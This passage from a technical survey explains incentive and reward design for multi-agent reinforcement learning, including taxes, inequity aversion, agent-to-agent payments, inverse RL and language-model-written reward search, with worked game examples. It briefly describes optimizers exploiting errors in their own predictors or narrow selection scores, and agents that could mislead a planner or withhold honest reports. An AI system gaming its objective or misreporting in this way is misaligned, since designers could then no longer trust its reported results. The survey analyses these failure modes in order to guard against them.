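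MetaGrad also did well in Cleanup, where agents collect apples that grow more slowly as waste builds up. Agents earn nothing for clearing the waste. The designer learned to pay one agent to clean while the other picked apples. Under dual-RL, the agents cleaned occasionally but rushed for any apple that appeared, and the total harvest stayed low.

To calculate the meta-gradient, the designer needs access to the agents' policies and learning updates. Yang and colleagues suggest replacing these with models fitted to the agents' observed behaviour. The designer would need such models for agents owned by other people, but Yang and colleagues didn't test them in their experiments.

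### The AI Economist

The AI Economist, by Zheng and colleagues, was an earlier attempt to learn a tax policy for a whole simulated economy. Its agents differ in skill, and they gather materials, build houses to earn coins and trade with one another. A central planner sets income tax rates for seven brackets at the start of each tax period, and the agents share the tax revenue equally at the end. The planner aims for both high productivity, measured by the total number of coins, and an equal distribution of coins.

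The planner and the agents learn at the same time by ordinary reinforcement learning, as in dual-RL. This makes training unstable, because the agents are adapting to a tax that keeps changing in response to them. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the agents without taxes first, then had the planner introduce taxes with a maximum rate that rose gradually.

Zheng and colleagues reported that their planner eventually did better than the United States federal tax schedule. Yang and colleagues couldn't reproduce this. Their planner went through a promising but unstable period after about 25,000 episodes and ended up doing worse than the federal schedule. They had to rebuild the method from the available information and used a smaller map, which may partly explain the failure.

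Without the two-phase training, MetaGrad beat both the federal schedule and the dual-RL planner on average over four runs. It taxed the lowest bracket, up to 10 coins, much more heavily than the federal schedule does, and the next bracket relatively lightly. Incomes were less equal than under the federal schedule, but productivity was higher. The less skilled agents also had higher incomes both before and after the tax revenue was shared out, apparently because there was more trade. When Yang and colleagues used two-phase training, one of MetaGrad's four runs collapsed after about 150,000 episodes.

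A tax schedule with a high rate on the lowest bracket gives agents a reason to move income between tax periods. Suppose the rate is 50% on the first 10 coins and 20% above that. An agent that earns 15 coins in each of two periods pays 6 in each, or 12 in total. If it delays its sales and earns all 30 in the second period, it pays 5 + 4 = 9, saving 3 coins without producing more. If rates rose with income, the delay would never lower its tax. A designer who lets an algorithm choose the rates should therefore check when agents earn their income as well as how much they earn.

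The designer's algorithm can also exploit its score. In one run with two-phase training, MetaGrad raised its score quickly after about 1,300 episodes by taxing the skilled agents until everyone had nearly the same income. Productivity had not yet fallen, so the combined score reached an early peak. The skilled agents then stopped earning much, and productivity hit its lowest point around episode 8,900. MetaGrad later lowered those taxes, and productivity recovered. In a real economy, such a mistake would do harm long before the algorithm corrected it.

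### Differentiating through the equilibrium

Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026), in *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, calculate directly how a small change in payoffs would change the equilibrium. They use correlated equilibria rather than Nash equilibria, which are unsuitable because a game may have several and they can appear or vanish as the payoffs change. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared signal, such as a traffic light, recommends an action to each agent, and no agent gains by ignoring its recommendation.

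The correlated equilibria of a game form a convex set. Thoma and colleagues enlarge this set by allowing agents to pass up gains of up to 0.01, then select the equilibrium with maximum entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as possible over the joint actions. There is always exactly one such equilibrium, and it has a gradient with respect to the payoffs almost everywhere, which a designer can follow.

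Calculating this equilibrium exactly for every trial would be slow, so a neural network trained in advance, called a differentiable equilibrium block, estimates it. A second network takes a problem description as input and proposes payments. The first network predicts how the agents will respond, and training adjusts the second network to improve the designer's score. Once trained, the second network can propose payments for a new problem without another search.

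Thoma and colleagues trained one such network for each of three tasks, with up to 16 actions per agent:

- In contract design, an employer can see the result of the work but not who contributed, and pays according to the result.
- In the inverse problem, the network designs a game whose equilibrium matches given behaviour.
- In scheduling, agents choose which machine will run their jobs, and taxes are meant to reduce the time until the busiest machine finishes.

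They then recalculated the equilibria with an exact solver. The table gives the averages for correlated equilibria.

| Task and measure | Estimated by the network | Exact solver |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts: increase in the employer's payoff | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Inverse problem: distance from the target (lower is better) | 0.056 | 0.175 |
| Scheduling: change in finishing time (lower is better) | −0.339 | −0.096 |

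The incentives still helped on average, but by much less than the network had predicted. With the exact solver, 43% of the scheduling taxes increased the finishing time, whereas the network had predicted 12%. Thoma and colleagues suspect that the network proposing payments had learned to exploit errors in the network predicting the response. They suggest continuing to train the predictor on the games that the proposing network produces. Until someone shows that this works, a designer should check every proposed incentive with an exact solver or a fresh training run.

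### Learning what the agents want

The methods so far assume that the designer knows the agents' original rewards or can simulate them well. Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design*, consider a planner that must learn the agents' preferences from their responses to payments while steering their behavior.

For example, an agent might prefer to harvest 4 units and lose (x − 4)² if it harvests x. The planner wants it to harvest 1 unit. With a tax of p per unit, the agent minimises (x − 4)² + px, so it harvests 4 − p/2. A tax of 6 achieves the target. A planner that doesn't know the preferred amount can start with a tax of 2, see the agent harvest 3, and work out that it would have harvested 4 without the tax.

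With many agents, noisy observations and more complicated costs, one trial is not enough. The planner therefore alternates between payments chosen to reveal the agents' preferences and payments that are best according to its current estimates. Vasileiou and colleagues prove that a payment proportional to the agent's action, plus a fixed amount, is enough to reach the planner's target.

The guarantee concerns regret, the gap between the planner's result and the result of a planner that knew everything from the start. After t rounds, the total squared regret grows no faster than √t × log t, so the average squared regret per round shrinks towards zero. The decline is slow, since going from 100 rounds to 10,000 lowers the bound on the average only about fivefold.

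This result depends on several assumptions:

- Actions vary continuously, and costs curve in such a way that every incentive leads to exactly one equilibrium.
- The agents play that equilibrium in every round.
- The planner knows the general form of the cost functions and has to learn only their coefficients.

The taxed harvest game fails the first condition because it has two actions and several equilibria between 1 and 2. The second condition excludes agents that change their behaviour now to mislead the planner and get better terms later. Incentive compatibility is meant to remove the reason for such deception, but a regret guarantee does not remove it.

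*Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to settings where actions change a shared state over time, such as the level of pollution in neighbouring countries. Average regret again falls towards zero, as does the average difference between taxes collected and subsidies paid. The state must follow linear equations that the planner knows exactly, and the game must have a unique equilibrium without payments.

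### Simulated agents, cost and several equilibria

An incentive tuned on simulated agents may fail with real ones. Mguni and colleagues reply that people's strategic behaviour often comes close to a Nash equilibrium and that testing tolls on real roads is expensive. Yang and colleagues add that future participants in markets and networks may themselves be reinforcement learners, like the simulated agents. Yang and colleagues' argument is better, but the simulated agents' rewards could still differ from those of the real ones.

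In the harvest game, suppose grabbing from a restrained co-player is worth 6, but the designer believes it is worth 5. A tax of 2.5 then leaves the grabber with 3.5, more than the 3 it would get for restraint, and the agents fall into the pattern in which one takes everything. A higher tax would allow for the error, and it takes no reward from the agents if none of them grab. But a higher tax also does more damage whenever the designer mistakenly fines an agent that showed restraint.

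Later methods need less computation than the first experiments did. MetaGrad doesn't need a complete training run for each incentive, and the networks that Thoma and colleagues trained can be applied to new problems without starting again. For very large populations, Corecco and colleagues replace the individual agents with a mean-field approximation, which tracks only the share of the population in each situation. They prove a bound on the error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N agents, so a population a hundred times larger makes the bound ten times smaller. However, the agents have to be interchangeable, and the skilled and unskilled workers in the AI Economist's economy are not, unless the designer includes skill in the description of each worker's situation.

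A game may have several equilibria under the same incentive, so the designer's prediction depends on guessing which one the agents will reach. Thoma and colleagues argue that the maximum-entropy equilibrium is a reasonable choice because, in contract design, it never gives the most optimistic estimate of the employer's payoff. It can still be a poor prediction. In the harvest game with a tax of 1.5, it gives each of the four outcomes a probability of one quarter and predicts an average harvest of 4.5. Two independent learners are more likely to settle on one grabbing and the other restraining itself, which gives a harvest of 5 that all goes to one agent.

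In a small game, the designer can calculate all the equilibria and judge an incentive by the worst one. A safer choice is an incentive that makes the intended action best for each agent whatever the others do. In the harvest game, a tax above 2 does this, so the designer doesn't have to predict which equilibrium the agents will find.

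## Rewards that depend on how other agents fare

A tax on grabbing works only if a central authority can detect grabbing and collect the money. Without one, the designer can make each agent's reward depend partly on how the others fare, or let the agents pay one another.

### Envy and guilt

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, used a formula that the economists Fehr and Schmidt had proposed to describe people who dislike unequal outcomes. Each agent trains on

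Uᵢ = rᵢ − (α / (N − 1)) Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − (β / (N − 1)) Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0),

where rᵢ is agent i's own reward, N is the number of agents, and the sums run over the other agents. The weight α sets the penalty for earning less than others, and β sets the penalty for earning more. Hughes and colleagues loosely describe the two penalties as envy and guilt.

With guilt alone (α = 0), the harvest game becomes:

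| | Co-player restrains | Co-player grabs |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3, 3 | 0, 5 − 5β |
| Grab | 5 − 5β, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent facing a restrained co-player gets 3 for restraint and 5 − 5β for grabbing. Mutual restraint is therefore an equilibrium when β is 0.4 or more. Mutual grabbing remains an equilibrium at any β, because both agents get 1, so β has no effect, and an agent that switches to restraint gets 0. Which equilibrium the agents learn depends on how they start, and the designer has to estimate that before training.

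Envy makes restraint even less attractive in this game, because it lowers the reward of a restrained agent facing a grabber from 0 to −5α. It can help only if the agent can act against a co-player that takes too much.

### The Cleanup and Harvest experiments

In a longer game, agents collect rewards at different moments, so a comparison at a single step says little about who is ahead. Hughes and colleagues therefore replaced each reward in the two penalties with a running total that gradually fades:

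eᵢ(t) = γλ eᵢ(t − 1) + rᵢ(t),

where γ is the discount factor and λ controls how quickly old rewards fade. They got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. A guilt weight of 0.05 looks tiny next to the 0.4 needed in the harvest game, but the agent pays the penalty at every step while the total fades. If γλ is 0.94, for example, an apple that no other agent matches adds about 17 to the running total, summed over all later steps. The agent then loses about 0.8 of that apple's value to guilt.

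Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents in two games. In Cleanup, the game in which MetaGrad learned to reward a cleaner, someone has to clear waste before apples will grow. Harvest, which is different from the two-agent harvest game, is a version of the orchard game that Perolat and colleagues studied. In both games, an agent can fire a beam at another agent, which lowers the target's reward by 50 and the shooter's by 1.

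| Game | Guilt | Envy |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | Large improvement, but nearly all agents must have it | No improvement |
| Harvest | Small improvement when all five agents have it | Large improvement, even with one agent in five |

In Cleanup, an agent with many apples can reduce its guilt by clearing waste, because this makes apples grow for the others. When all five agents in a group had the guilt term, two of them regularly did most of the cleaning. Fining agents for eating apples doesn't have this effect, because it doesn't make cleaning more rewarding.

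In Harvest, the agents have to leave apples alone, and guilt gives a noisy signal about when to do so. An envious agent instead fines those that get ahead, which discourages them from overharvesting as they do it. This is wasteful because each fine takes 51 points from the group, the reward for 51 apples. Hughes and colleagues found that fines consumed a large part of what the group gained.

The guilt penalty in Cleanup and the envy penalty in Harvest both stopped helping when Hughes and colleagues delayed them. The penalties therefore seem to work partly like a shaping reward, by making the harm from selfish behaviour affect an agent's reward earlier in training.

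The Harvest result may not be robust. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), the collective reward of inequity-averse agents in Harvest rose quickly but then fell well below its peak. By the end of a game, the agents had left hardly any apples on the map.

### Social value orientation

Social value orientation is a psychological measure of how a person prefers to divide resources between themselves and others. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) distinguishes people who maximise their own outcome, their lead over others, the combined outcome, or other people's outcomes.

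*Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) gives a version for learning agents that measures how rewards are split using an angle, arctan(others' average reward / own reward). The angle is 0° when the agent has all the reward, 45° when rewards are equal and 90° when the others have all of it. The designer chooses a target angle, and the agent loses reward in proportion to how far its angle is from the target.

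With a target of 45°, mutual restraint and mutual grabbing in the harvest game are both exactly on target because the agents receive equal rewards. If only one agent grabs, each is 45° off target. Mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium when the penalty for missing by 45° is at least 2, but mutual grabbing remains an equilibrium, as it does with guilt.

### Unequal agents and hidden rewards

These formulas rely on differences in reward reflecting differences in behaviour, which they often don't when agents have different roles. Demir and colleagues give an example with two prisoners, the second of whom serves five extra years whatever happens because of an earlier conviction. If both cooperate, the first serves one year and the second serves six. If the second defects, the first serves three years and the second serves five.

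When the other prisoner cooperates, the disadvantaged prisoner can reduce the gap between them from five years to two by defecting, so an envy penalty gives that prisoner an extra reason to defect. To prevent this, Demir and colleagues rescale each agent's running total between the lowest and highest values it has reached so far. They also give more weight to fairness for agents with more influence on the environment. In games with unequal agents, these changes led to cooperation sooner than the standard formulas did.

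Another difficulty is that each agent needs to know the others' rewards, which companies may have no reason to share. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) has each agent learn to predict its own reward and apply the prediction to what it sees the others do. If all the agents value the same events equally, the prediction estimates the others' actual rewards. Otherwise, it estimates what the observing agent would have earned in their place.

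In Cleanup and in Escape Room, where some agents must pull a lever so that others can leave, the best of these agents matched agents that saw the true rewards. In Cleanup, the agents with inequity aversion produced more, and their worst-off agent earned more than twice as much. In a version of Harvest, agents that saw the true rewards produced the most, but one agent received nearly all of the extra. Mohamed and colleagues found that the most productive arrangements often left one agent with almost nothing, so a designer should check the lowest return as well as the total.

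### Letting agents pay one another

Suppose each agent in the harvest game promises to pay its co-player m whenever the co-player restrains itself. If both keep their promises, the payoffs are:

| | Co-player restrains | Co-player grabs |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3, 3 | m, 5 − m |
| Grab | 5 − m, m | 1, 1 |

When both agents restrain themselves, the payments cancel out. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium if m is at least 2, and if m is above 2, restraint is better whatever the co-player does. These are the same thresholds as for a tax on grabbing, but here nobody enforces the payment. Once the co-player has restrained itself, an agent gains m by breaking its promise to pay. In a single round, both agents would therefore withhold payment, and if they expected this of each other, both would grab.

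Yang, Li and colleagues proposed a method for learning such payments in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020). It resembles the later MetaGrad, except that each agent sets its own payments to serve its own interests:

1. The agents play an episode. Each agent sees what the others do and can pay each of them an amount between zero and a fixed maximum.
2. Each agent adds the payments it receives to its own reward and updates its policy.
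3. The agents play another episode with the updated policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its payment rule to increase what it earned from the environment in the second episode, minus a weighted cost for what it paid in the first.

In the fourth step, as in MetaGrad, the payer multiplies a payment's effect on the recipient's update by the update's effect on a score, which here is the payer's own earnings. Let η be the parameters of agent i's payment rule, θⱼ′ the parameters of agent j's policy after its update, and Jᵢ what agent i earns from the environment in the second episode. Then

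∂Jᵢ/∂η = Σⱼ (∂θⱼ′/∂η) × (∂Jᵢ/∂θⱼ′).

The payer can calculate the first factor because the payment is part of the reward in the recipient's update formula. The method evaluates a payment by how the recipient behaves afterwards, so withholding it has a drawback as well as an immediate benefit.

For example, suppose both agents restrain themselves half the time and m is 1. Restraint then earns a recipient 2.5 on average and grabbing earns 3. If a learning step changes the recipient's probability of restraint by 0.1 times the difference, the probability drops from 0.5 to 0.45. With a payment of 1.1, it drops only to 0.46.

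A payer earns 3.5 more on average when its co-player restrains itself than when the co-player grabs, so a 0.01 increase in the probability of restraint is worth 0.035. The extra payment of 0.1 that produces this increase costs 0.05 on average, because the payer makes it half the time. If the payer counts this cost in full, it will reduce the payment, and mutual restraint will never develop. It will increase the payment only if it gives the cost a weight below 0.7. The method undervalues payments because it counts their effect on only one learning update, although a recipient may need many updates to change its behaviour.

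Yang and colleagues ran into this problem in their experiments. A high cost weight drove payments to zero before the agents could learn what the payments achieved, while a weight of zero could lead to pointless spending. They used a weight of 0.0001 in Cleanup and zero in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Their proof that two such agents converge to mutual cooperation in that game also leaves out the cost, so it doesn't apply to agents that have to fund their payments in full.

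### What the paying agents learned

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two agents that rewarded each other came close to full cooperation. In Escape Room, such agents came close to the best possible totals of 9 with two agents and 8 with three. Ordinary learners never found a cooperative solution. When Yang and colleagues gave them an extra action for rewarding others, some runs succeeded, but the results varied widely. A version in which each agent estimated the others' policies from their behaviour also solved both Escape Room games, though more slowly.

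In two-agent Cleanup, one agent cleared waste while the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. The pair earned more reward than inequity-averse agents and came close to a centrally trained team that maximised their total reward. The inequity-averse agents had guilt but no envy, which suited this game.

However, some rewards were undeserved. During training, Yang and colleagues periodically tested the reward-giving agent in Cleanup with scripted agents. In the later tests, it rewarded one that fired the cleaning beam but missed the waste. Its training partner was cleaning reliably by then, so the reward-giver may have lost the ability to tell a hit from a miss. A recipient that discovered this could have collected rewards without cleaning anything.

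In a version of Escape Room where only one agent could pull the lever and only the other could pay, the pair again came close to the best total of 9. But the agent pulling the lever averaged less than zero even after payments, when it could have earned zero by staying still. Once this agent had learned to pull the lever and was exploring less, the other could pay it less than it lost by pulling, and it would still pull. The method discourages withholding payment only as long as the recipient would respond by changing its behaviour.

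When Yang and colleagues paired a paying agent with an ordinary learner in the prisoner's dilemma, the learner cooperated and the paying agent defected. The harvest game shows why this is profitable. An agent that always grabs can get its co-player to show restraint by paying it slightly more than 1. The payer keeps almost 4, more than the 3 it would earn from mutual restraint, while the recipient gets barely more than it would from mutual grabbing. Recipients can't refuse payments, and Yang and colleagues leave open how to stop an agent from using payments to exploit others.

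### When the reward scale changes

Multiplying every payoff in the harvest game by 10 preserves the dilemma, but a promise of 2 no longer works. Grabbing from a restrained co-player now earns 50 − 2 = 48, compared with 30 for restraint, so the promise has to be at least 20. If 10 is added to every payoff instead, a promise of 2 still works, because the gaps between payoffs stay the same. A guilt weight of 0.4 works even when the payoffs are multiplied, because the penalty grows with the gap between the agents' rewards.

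*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a payment method called DRIVE that adjusts to the reward scale. When a step goes at least as well as an agent expected, the agent reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own recent average reward minus the reported reward. The reporting agent adds the lowest reply to its reward, and each neighbour subtracts the lowest difference it has calculated from its own reward.

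If one agent in the harvest game keeps grabbing from a restrained co-player, the reply is 0 − 5 = −5, which leaves the grabber with 0 and the restrained agent with 5. Restraint then earns more than grabbing against both a restrained co-player (3 rather than 0) and a grabber (5 rather than 1). Since the replies are differences in reward, they scale with the payoffs.

Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE in the prisoner's dilemma, two versions of a coin-collecting game and a 12-agent version of Harvest. With stable rewards, it did about as well in the coin and Harvest games as MATE, a method in which agents give each other rewards of a fixed size. They then changed the games' rewards during training in four ways, including a steady rise to five times the original values and a decline to about 2% of them. DRIVE lost cooperation only briefly, when the rewards in one schedule came close to zero.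 MATE got much worse in almost every case, and the method from Yang and colleagues continued to do well only in the four-agent coin game.

Inequity aversion failed in the prisoner's dilemma even before the rewards changed, but this was a weak test of it. Altmann and colleagues used the weights from Hughes and colleagues, including a guilt weight (β) of 0.05. Under the payoffs in Altmann and colleagues' table, mutual cooperation requires a guilt weight of at least 1/3.

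DRIVE also depends on honest reports. A grabber that doesn't report its reward avoids the penalty and keeps the full 5. Altmann and colleagues argue that an agent gains no stable advantage by staying silent because it gives up reward it might have received from other agents, but in a two-agent game a grabber has more to lose than to gain by reporting. A neighbour could also increase its own reward by understating its average. The designer therefore needs some way to verify the reports, or control over the software of all the agents.

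### Exploitation by selfish co-players

Whether a selfish co-player can exploit an agent that cares about others' rewards depends on the form that care takes. Suppose an agent adds w times its co-player's reward to its own. If the co-player shows restraint, the agent gets 3 + 3w from restraint and 5 from grabbing. If the co-player grabs, the agent gets 5w from restraint and 1 + w from grabbing. When w is above 2/3, restraint is better in both cases, so a selfish co-player can grab and the agent will still do best by showing restraint.

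Two agents of this kind avoid the bad equilibrium that guilt does not remove. But a selfish co-player can grab from such an agent in every round, earning 5 and leaving it with 0. The agent has no reason to respond, however long it learns.

Guilt gives better protection, because an agent with guilt alone still does best to grab when its co-player grabs. If the guilty agent keeps learning, it will stop restraining itself, and the selfish co-player will end up with 1. If its policy is fixed after training among other guilty agents, it may keep restraining itself and earn 0. An owner who removes the guilt term from one agent therefore earns 5 instead of 3 if the co-players' policies are fixed, but only 1 if they adapt.

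The Cleanup experiment suggests that agents with a guilt term are vulnerable in larger groups too. Hughes and colleagues call them "quite exploitable" because cooperation required nearly the whole group to have the term. An agent that cleans while selfish co-players eat the apples falls behind them, so the guilt term no longer penalizes it and it has little incentive to keep cleaning. In Harvest, one envious agent was enough because it could punish the others, although fining them reduced its own reward.

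*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) applies a similar standard to language-model agents, which should stop cooperating once they have evidence that a partner is uncooperative. In the repeated harvest game, an agent meets this standard if it restrains itself until the other agent grabs. Against a co-player that always grabs, it earns 0 in the first round and 1 in every later round, so it loses only one round's payoff by starting with restraint.

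Training with varied co-players may also help. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in groups with either similar or different social value orientations. Agents from the mixed groups learned policies that performed and generalised better than those from the similar groups. This doesn't guarantee that an agent will resist an unfamiliar, selfish co-player, so the designer still has to test it with co-players it didn't meet in training.

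## Deriving rewards from demonstrations, search or a language model

A designer who can't write a suitable reward by hand may still be able to show the agents what to do or score their behaviour afterwards. Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from demonstrations. Reward search trains agents on many candidate rewards and keeps the one whose agents score best. Since 2023, language models have often written these candidate rewards.

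### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for rewards that would explain agents' recorded behavior. When there are several agents, researchers usually assume that the recorded joint policy is an equilibrium, so they look for reward functions that would make it one.

Many earlier methods solve a game again and again while they adjust the rewards, which is slow. Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace the game with one single-agent problem per agent:

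1. Estimate every agent's policy from the records.
2. Choose one agent and hold the others' policies fixed.
3. Infer that agent's reward with a single-agent method.
4. Repeat for each of the others.

They prove that the recorded behaviour is then an approximate equilibrium under the inferred rewards. For single-round games, they also prove that agents trained on the inferred rewards end up close to an equilibrium of the original game. That proof assumes agents can't affect one another's states, which is rarely true in longer games.

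The method still did fairly well in a longer game, where one agent heads for a landmark and an opponent tries to push it away. After training on the inferred rewards, neither player could gain more than about 0.07 by changing its policy, compared with 0.01 for the demonstrators and 41 for random policies. However, the agent heading for the landmark earned less than its demonstrator had (−6.5 rather than −3.8).

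### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour. Standard methods exclude such trivial rewards, but many other rewards still fit the same demonstrations.

Suppose the demonstrations show two agents that always restrain themselves in the harvest game. They might do so because each has a guilt weight of 0.5, or because the designer taxes grabbing at 2.5. The table gives an agent's reward in each case.

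| | Co-player restrains: restrain or grab | Co-player grabs: restrain or grab |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt weight of 0.5 | 3 or 2.5 | 0 or 1 |
| Tax of 2.5 | 3 or 2.5 | 0 or −1.5 |

The two rewards are identical as long as the co-player restrains itself, which is the only case in the demonstrations. When the co-player grabs, the rewards differ, and the guilty agent would grab too while the taxed agent would still restrain itself.

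The single-agent method can't answer this question, because the rewards it infers don't depend on what the other agents do. Here it would infer that restraint is always better, and an agent trained on that reward would let a selfish co-player take everything. If the demonstrated co-player had varied its behaviour, the method would have recovered only an average over it, as *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out.

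Fu and colleagues found the same problem in the game of Chicken, in which two drivers approach a junction and each either swerves or goes straight. Their demonstrations showed the equilibrium in which the first driver swerves and the second goes straight. The inferred rewards gave the first driver 0.255 for swerving and −0.245 for going straight, whatever the other did, whereas in the original game that driver would go straight if the other swerved. Under the inferred rewards, both drivers get what they prefer, so they are no longer in conflict.

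### Unfamiliar bidders and identifiable rewards

Fu and colleagues measured the harm this ambiguity causes in an auction where four simulated bidders competed for an item and the winner paid its own bid. They inferred the first bidder's reward from this auction, then lowered the other three bidders' average valuations by 1 and let all four adapt. The table shows the first bidder's average payoff.

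| How the bidder chooses its bids | Original rivals | New rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its true reward | 0.257 | 0.464 |
| Copies the demonstrated bidding rule | 0.208 | 0.386 |
| Trains on a reward inferred as a neural network | 0.223 | 0.366 |
| Trains on a reward with one unknown, its average valuation | 0.252 | 0.458 |

The neural network could represent almost any reward, and it did no better than copying when it faced new rivals. The last method did almost as well as knowing the true reward because the auction's rules supplied all of the reward except one number, so the designer had in effect already written most of it.

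An inferred reward is reliable with new co-players only if just one reward in the permitted class fits the observed behaviour. The usual kinds of auction meet this condition under mild assumptions. For two-player competitive Markov games, *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) gives a condition for uniqueness based on the rank of a system of equations. When that condition fails, its method returns the whole set of rewards that fit, so the designer can see how much is still unknown. Fu and colleagues suggest recording the same agent with many different co-players, but they didn't test this. In the harvest example, one round against a grabber would distinguish guilt from the tax.

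Inferring a reward from demonstrations assumes that somebody can already demonstrate the intended behaviour. For a team, that means collecting well-coordinated demonstrations from every member at once. If the demonstrators grab what they can for themselves, the inferred reward will favour doing the same.

### Reward search and Eureka

Reward search needs no demonstrations. The designer supplies a task score F, such as the share of attempts that succeed, and searches for the reward R that maximises F(A(R)), where A(R) is the policy the learning algorithm produces by training on R. This can work even when success is too rare for an agent to learn from F directly, because the search uses F only to compare trained policies.

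Early searches mostly adjusted numbers in a fixed template. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) had the language model GPT-4 write the whole reward as a program. GPT-4 received the simulator's source code and a description of the task, but no existing reward, and wrote 16 candidates. The researchers trained a policy on each candidate and scored the policy. They then gave GPT-4 the best candidate, with a log of how the score and each part of the reward had changed during training, and asked for 16 more. Each search had five such rounds, and they ran five searches per task.

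On 29 simulated robot tasks, the resulting rewards beat those written by the benchmarks' researchers in 83% of cases, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. On the nine tasks where Ma and colleagues tested the effect of the log, leaving out the details of the reward's parts lowered the average normalised score by 28.6%. These results use the same score that guided the search, which they acknowledge may not match what people want. When they had a person describe what was wrong with a simulated humanoid's running, the revised reward produced a slower runner with a steadier gait. A large majority of 20 viewers preferred this runner to the one with the best score.

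### Rewards for two cooks

In March 2026, Urgun and Gungor's *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* applied this kind of search to a cooperative team. The team plays Overcooked-AI, in which two cooks fetch ingredients, cook soup and deliver it. It earns 20 points for each soup it delivers within 200 steps and nothing for fetching or cooking.

The language model receives a description of the task, a list of the quantities the simulator records, the format a reward program must follow, and summaries of earlier candidates. Each program it writes calculates a separate bonus for each cook, and the learner multiplies this bonus by a fixed weight and adds it to the team's reward.

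Before training, every program must pass a set of checks that Urgun and Gungor call a validity envelope. The program must accept the right inputs and return the right outputs, give the same result every time, keep its bonuses within limits and still work if some data are missing. If it crashes, the model gets the error message and a limited number of attempts to repair the program. These checks catch broken programs and excessive bonuses, but not bad incentives. A small bonus for picking up a plate would pass, even if a cook could collect it repeatedly by putting the plate down and picking it up again.

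Urgun and Gungor then train new policies from scratch on each valid program with multi-agent proximal policy optimisation (MAPPO), which changes the agents' policies in small steps, using a shared estimate of future reward based on the state of the whole game during training. They select the program whose agents earn the most reward from deliveries alone, so a bonus for handling plates helps a candidate only if it leads to more soup being delivered.

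The search had two generations of four candidates, each trained for only 21 iterations. Between generations, the language model received the score and three diagnostics: how unevenly the program divided its bonuses, how closely the two cooks' bonuses rose and fell together, and how strongly one cook's actions depended on the other's.

| Kitchen | Delivery reward only | Best of generation 1 | Best of generation 2 |
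|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 148 | 180 | 188 |
| Forced Coordination | 32 | 55 | 103 |
| Coordination Ring | 13 | 102 | 153 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 231 | 322 | 381 |

The figures are average points per episode. The largest relative gains came in Coordination Ring, where the cooks share a circular corridor and easily block each other, and in Forced Coordination, where a counter separates them and they must pass ingredients across it.

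The comparison doesn't show that a language model writes better intermediate rewards than a person, because the baseline agents had none. The baseline results for Coordination Ring are also inconsistent, since the reported average of 0.15 deliveries would earn 3 points, but the reported score is 13.

Urgun and Gungor don't name the language model or say how many training runs each result is based on. The spread they report is between test episodes of the trained policies, not between training runs, so luck in training could explain part of the gains. If eight equally good rewards had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 20 points, the best would score about 28 points above their true average. That is most of the 40-point gain in Cramped Room, but only about a fifth of the 140-point gain in Coordination Ring.

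The cooks' actions became more dependent on each other in all four kitchens. Urgun and Gungor interpret this as better coordination, but they didn't run the search without the diagnostics, so it isn't clear whether the diagnostics helped the model write better rewards.

### Testing a reward in new kitchens

*GARDEN* (Urgun, October 2026), a follow-up, corrects several of these weaknesses. A language-model agent develops one reward program on three scenarios. It can read the source code, examine recorded behaviour and run up to two trial trainings for each of its six candidates. The program is then frozen, and new agents train with it in scenarios that the language model never saw.

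The baseline this time is the game's default reward, which in Overcooked includes 3 points for putting an ingredient in a pot and 5 for picking up cooked soup. In two new kitchens, the generated reward raised the task return by 58.2% and 52.5%. Urgun also tested the method in a remake of the StarCraft battles described earlier, where it raised the average win rate in two new scenarios from 51.0% to 89.9%.

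Two simpler searches with the same number of candidates and trials also did well in the battles. One that gave the language model only standard training statistics reached 84.2%, and one modelled on Eureka reached 79.2%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the search itself, and letting the language model investigate freely added about six percentage points.

The default reward may have been at a disadvantage in the kitchens. Its intermediate bonuses normally fade during training, but Urgun kept them constant to match the generated reward.

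Testing a reward in new scenarios helps catch one that did well by luck or suits only one kitchen. Urgun judged the new kitchens by deliveries too, so these tests don't show whether deliveries are a good measure.

### The selection score becomes the specification

The search selects only for what the selection score measures, so anything the score leaves out can get worse. In Cramped Room, the winner of the second generation made more invalid deliveries per episode than the winner of the first (0.75 compared with 0.25), but it also delivered more soup, which was all the score counted. The difference is small, but a search can make much larger mistakes in the same way.

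In a hypothetical case, a designer wants agents to harvest an orchard without exhausting it. To save time, the designer selects rewards by how many apples the agents pick in the first 100 steps. Reward A includes a bonus for picking quickly, and agents trained with it strip the orchard. Reward B includes a bonus for leaving a few apples in each area so that the apples grow back.

| | Selection score: apples in 100 steps | Held-out measure: apples in 1,000 steps |
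|---|---|---|
| Reward A | 120 | 120 |
| Reward B | 90 | 900 |

The search chooses A. Neither program contains an error, and the agents trained on A don't exploit a flaw in the simulator. With more candidates, the search might find a reward whose agents strip the orchard even faster.

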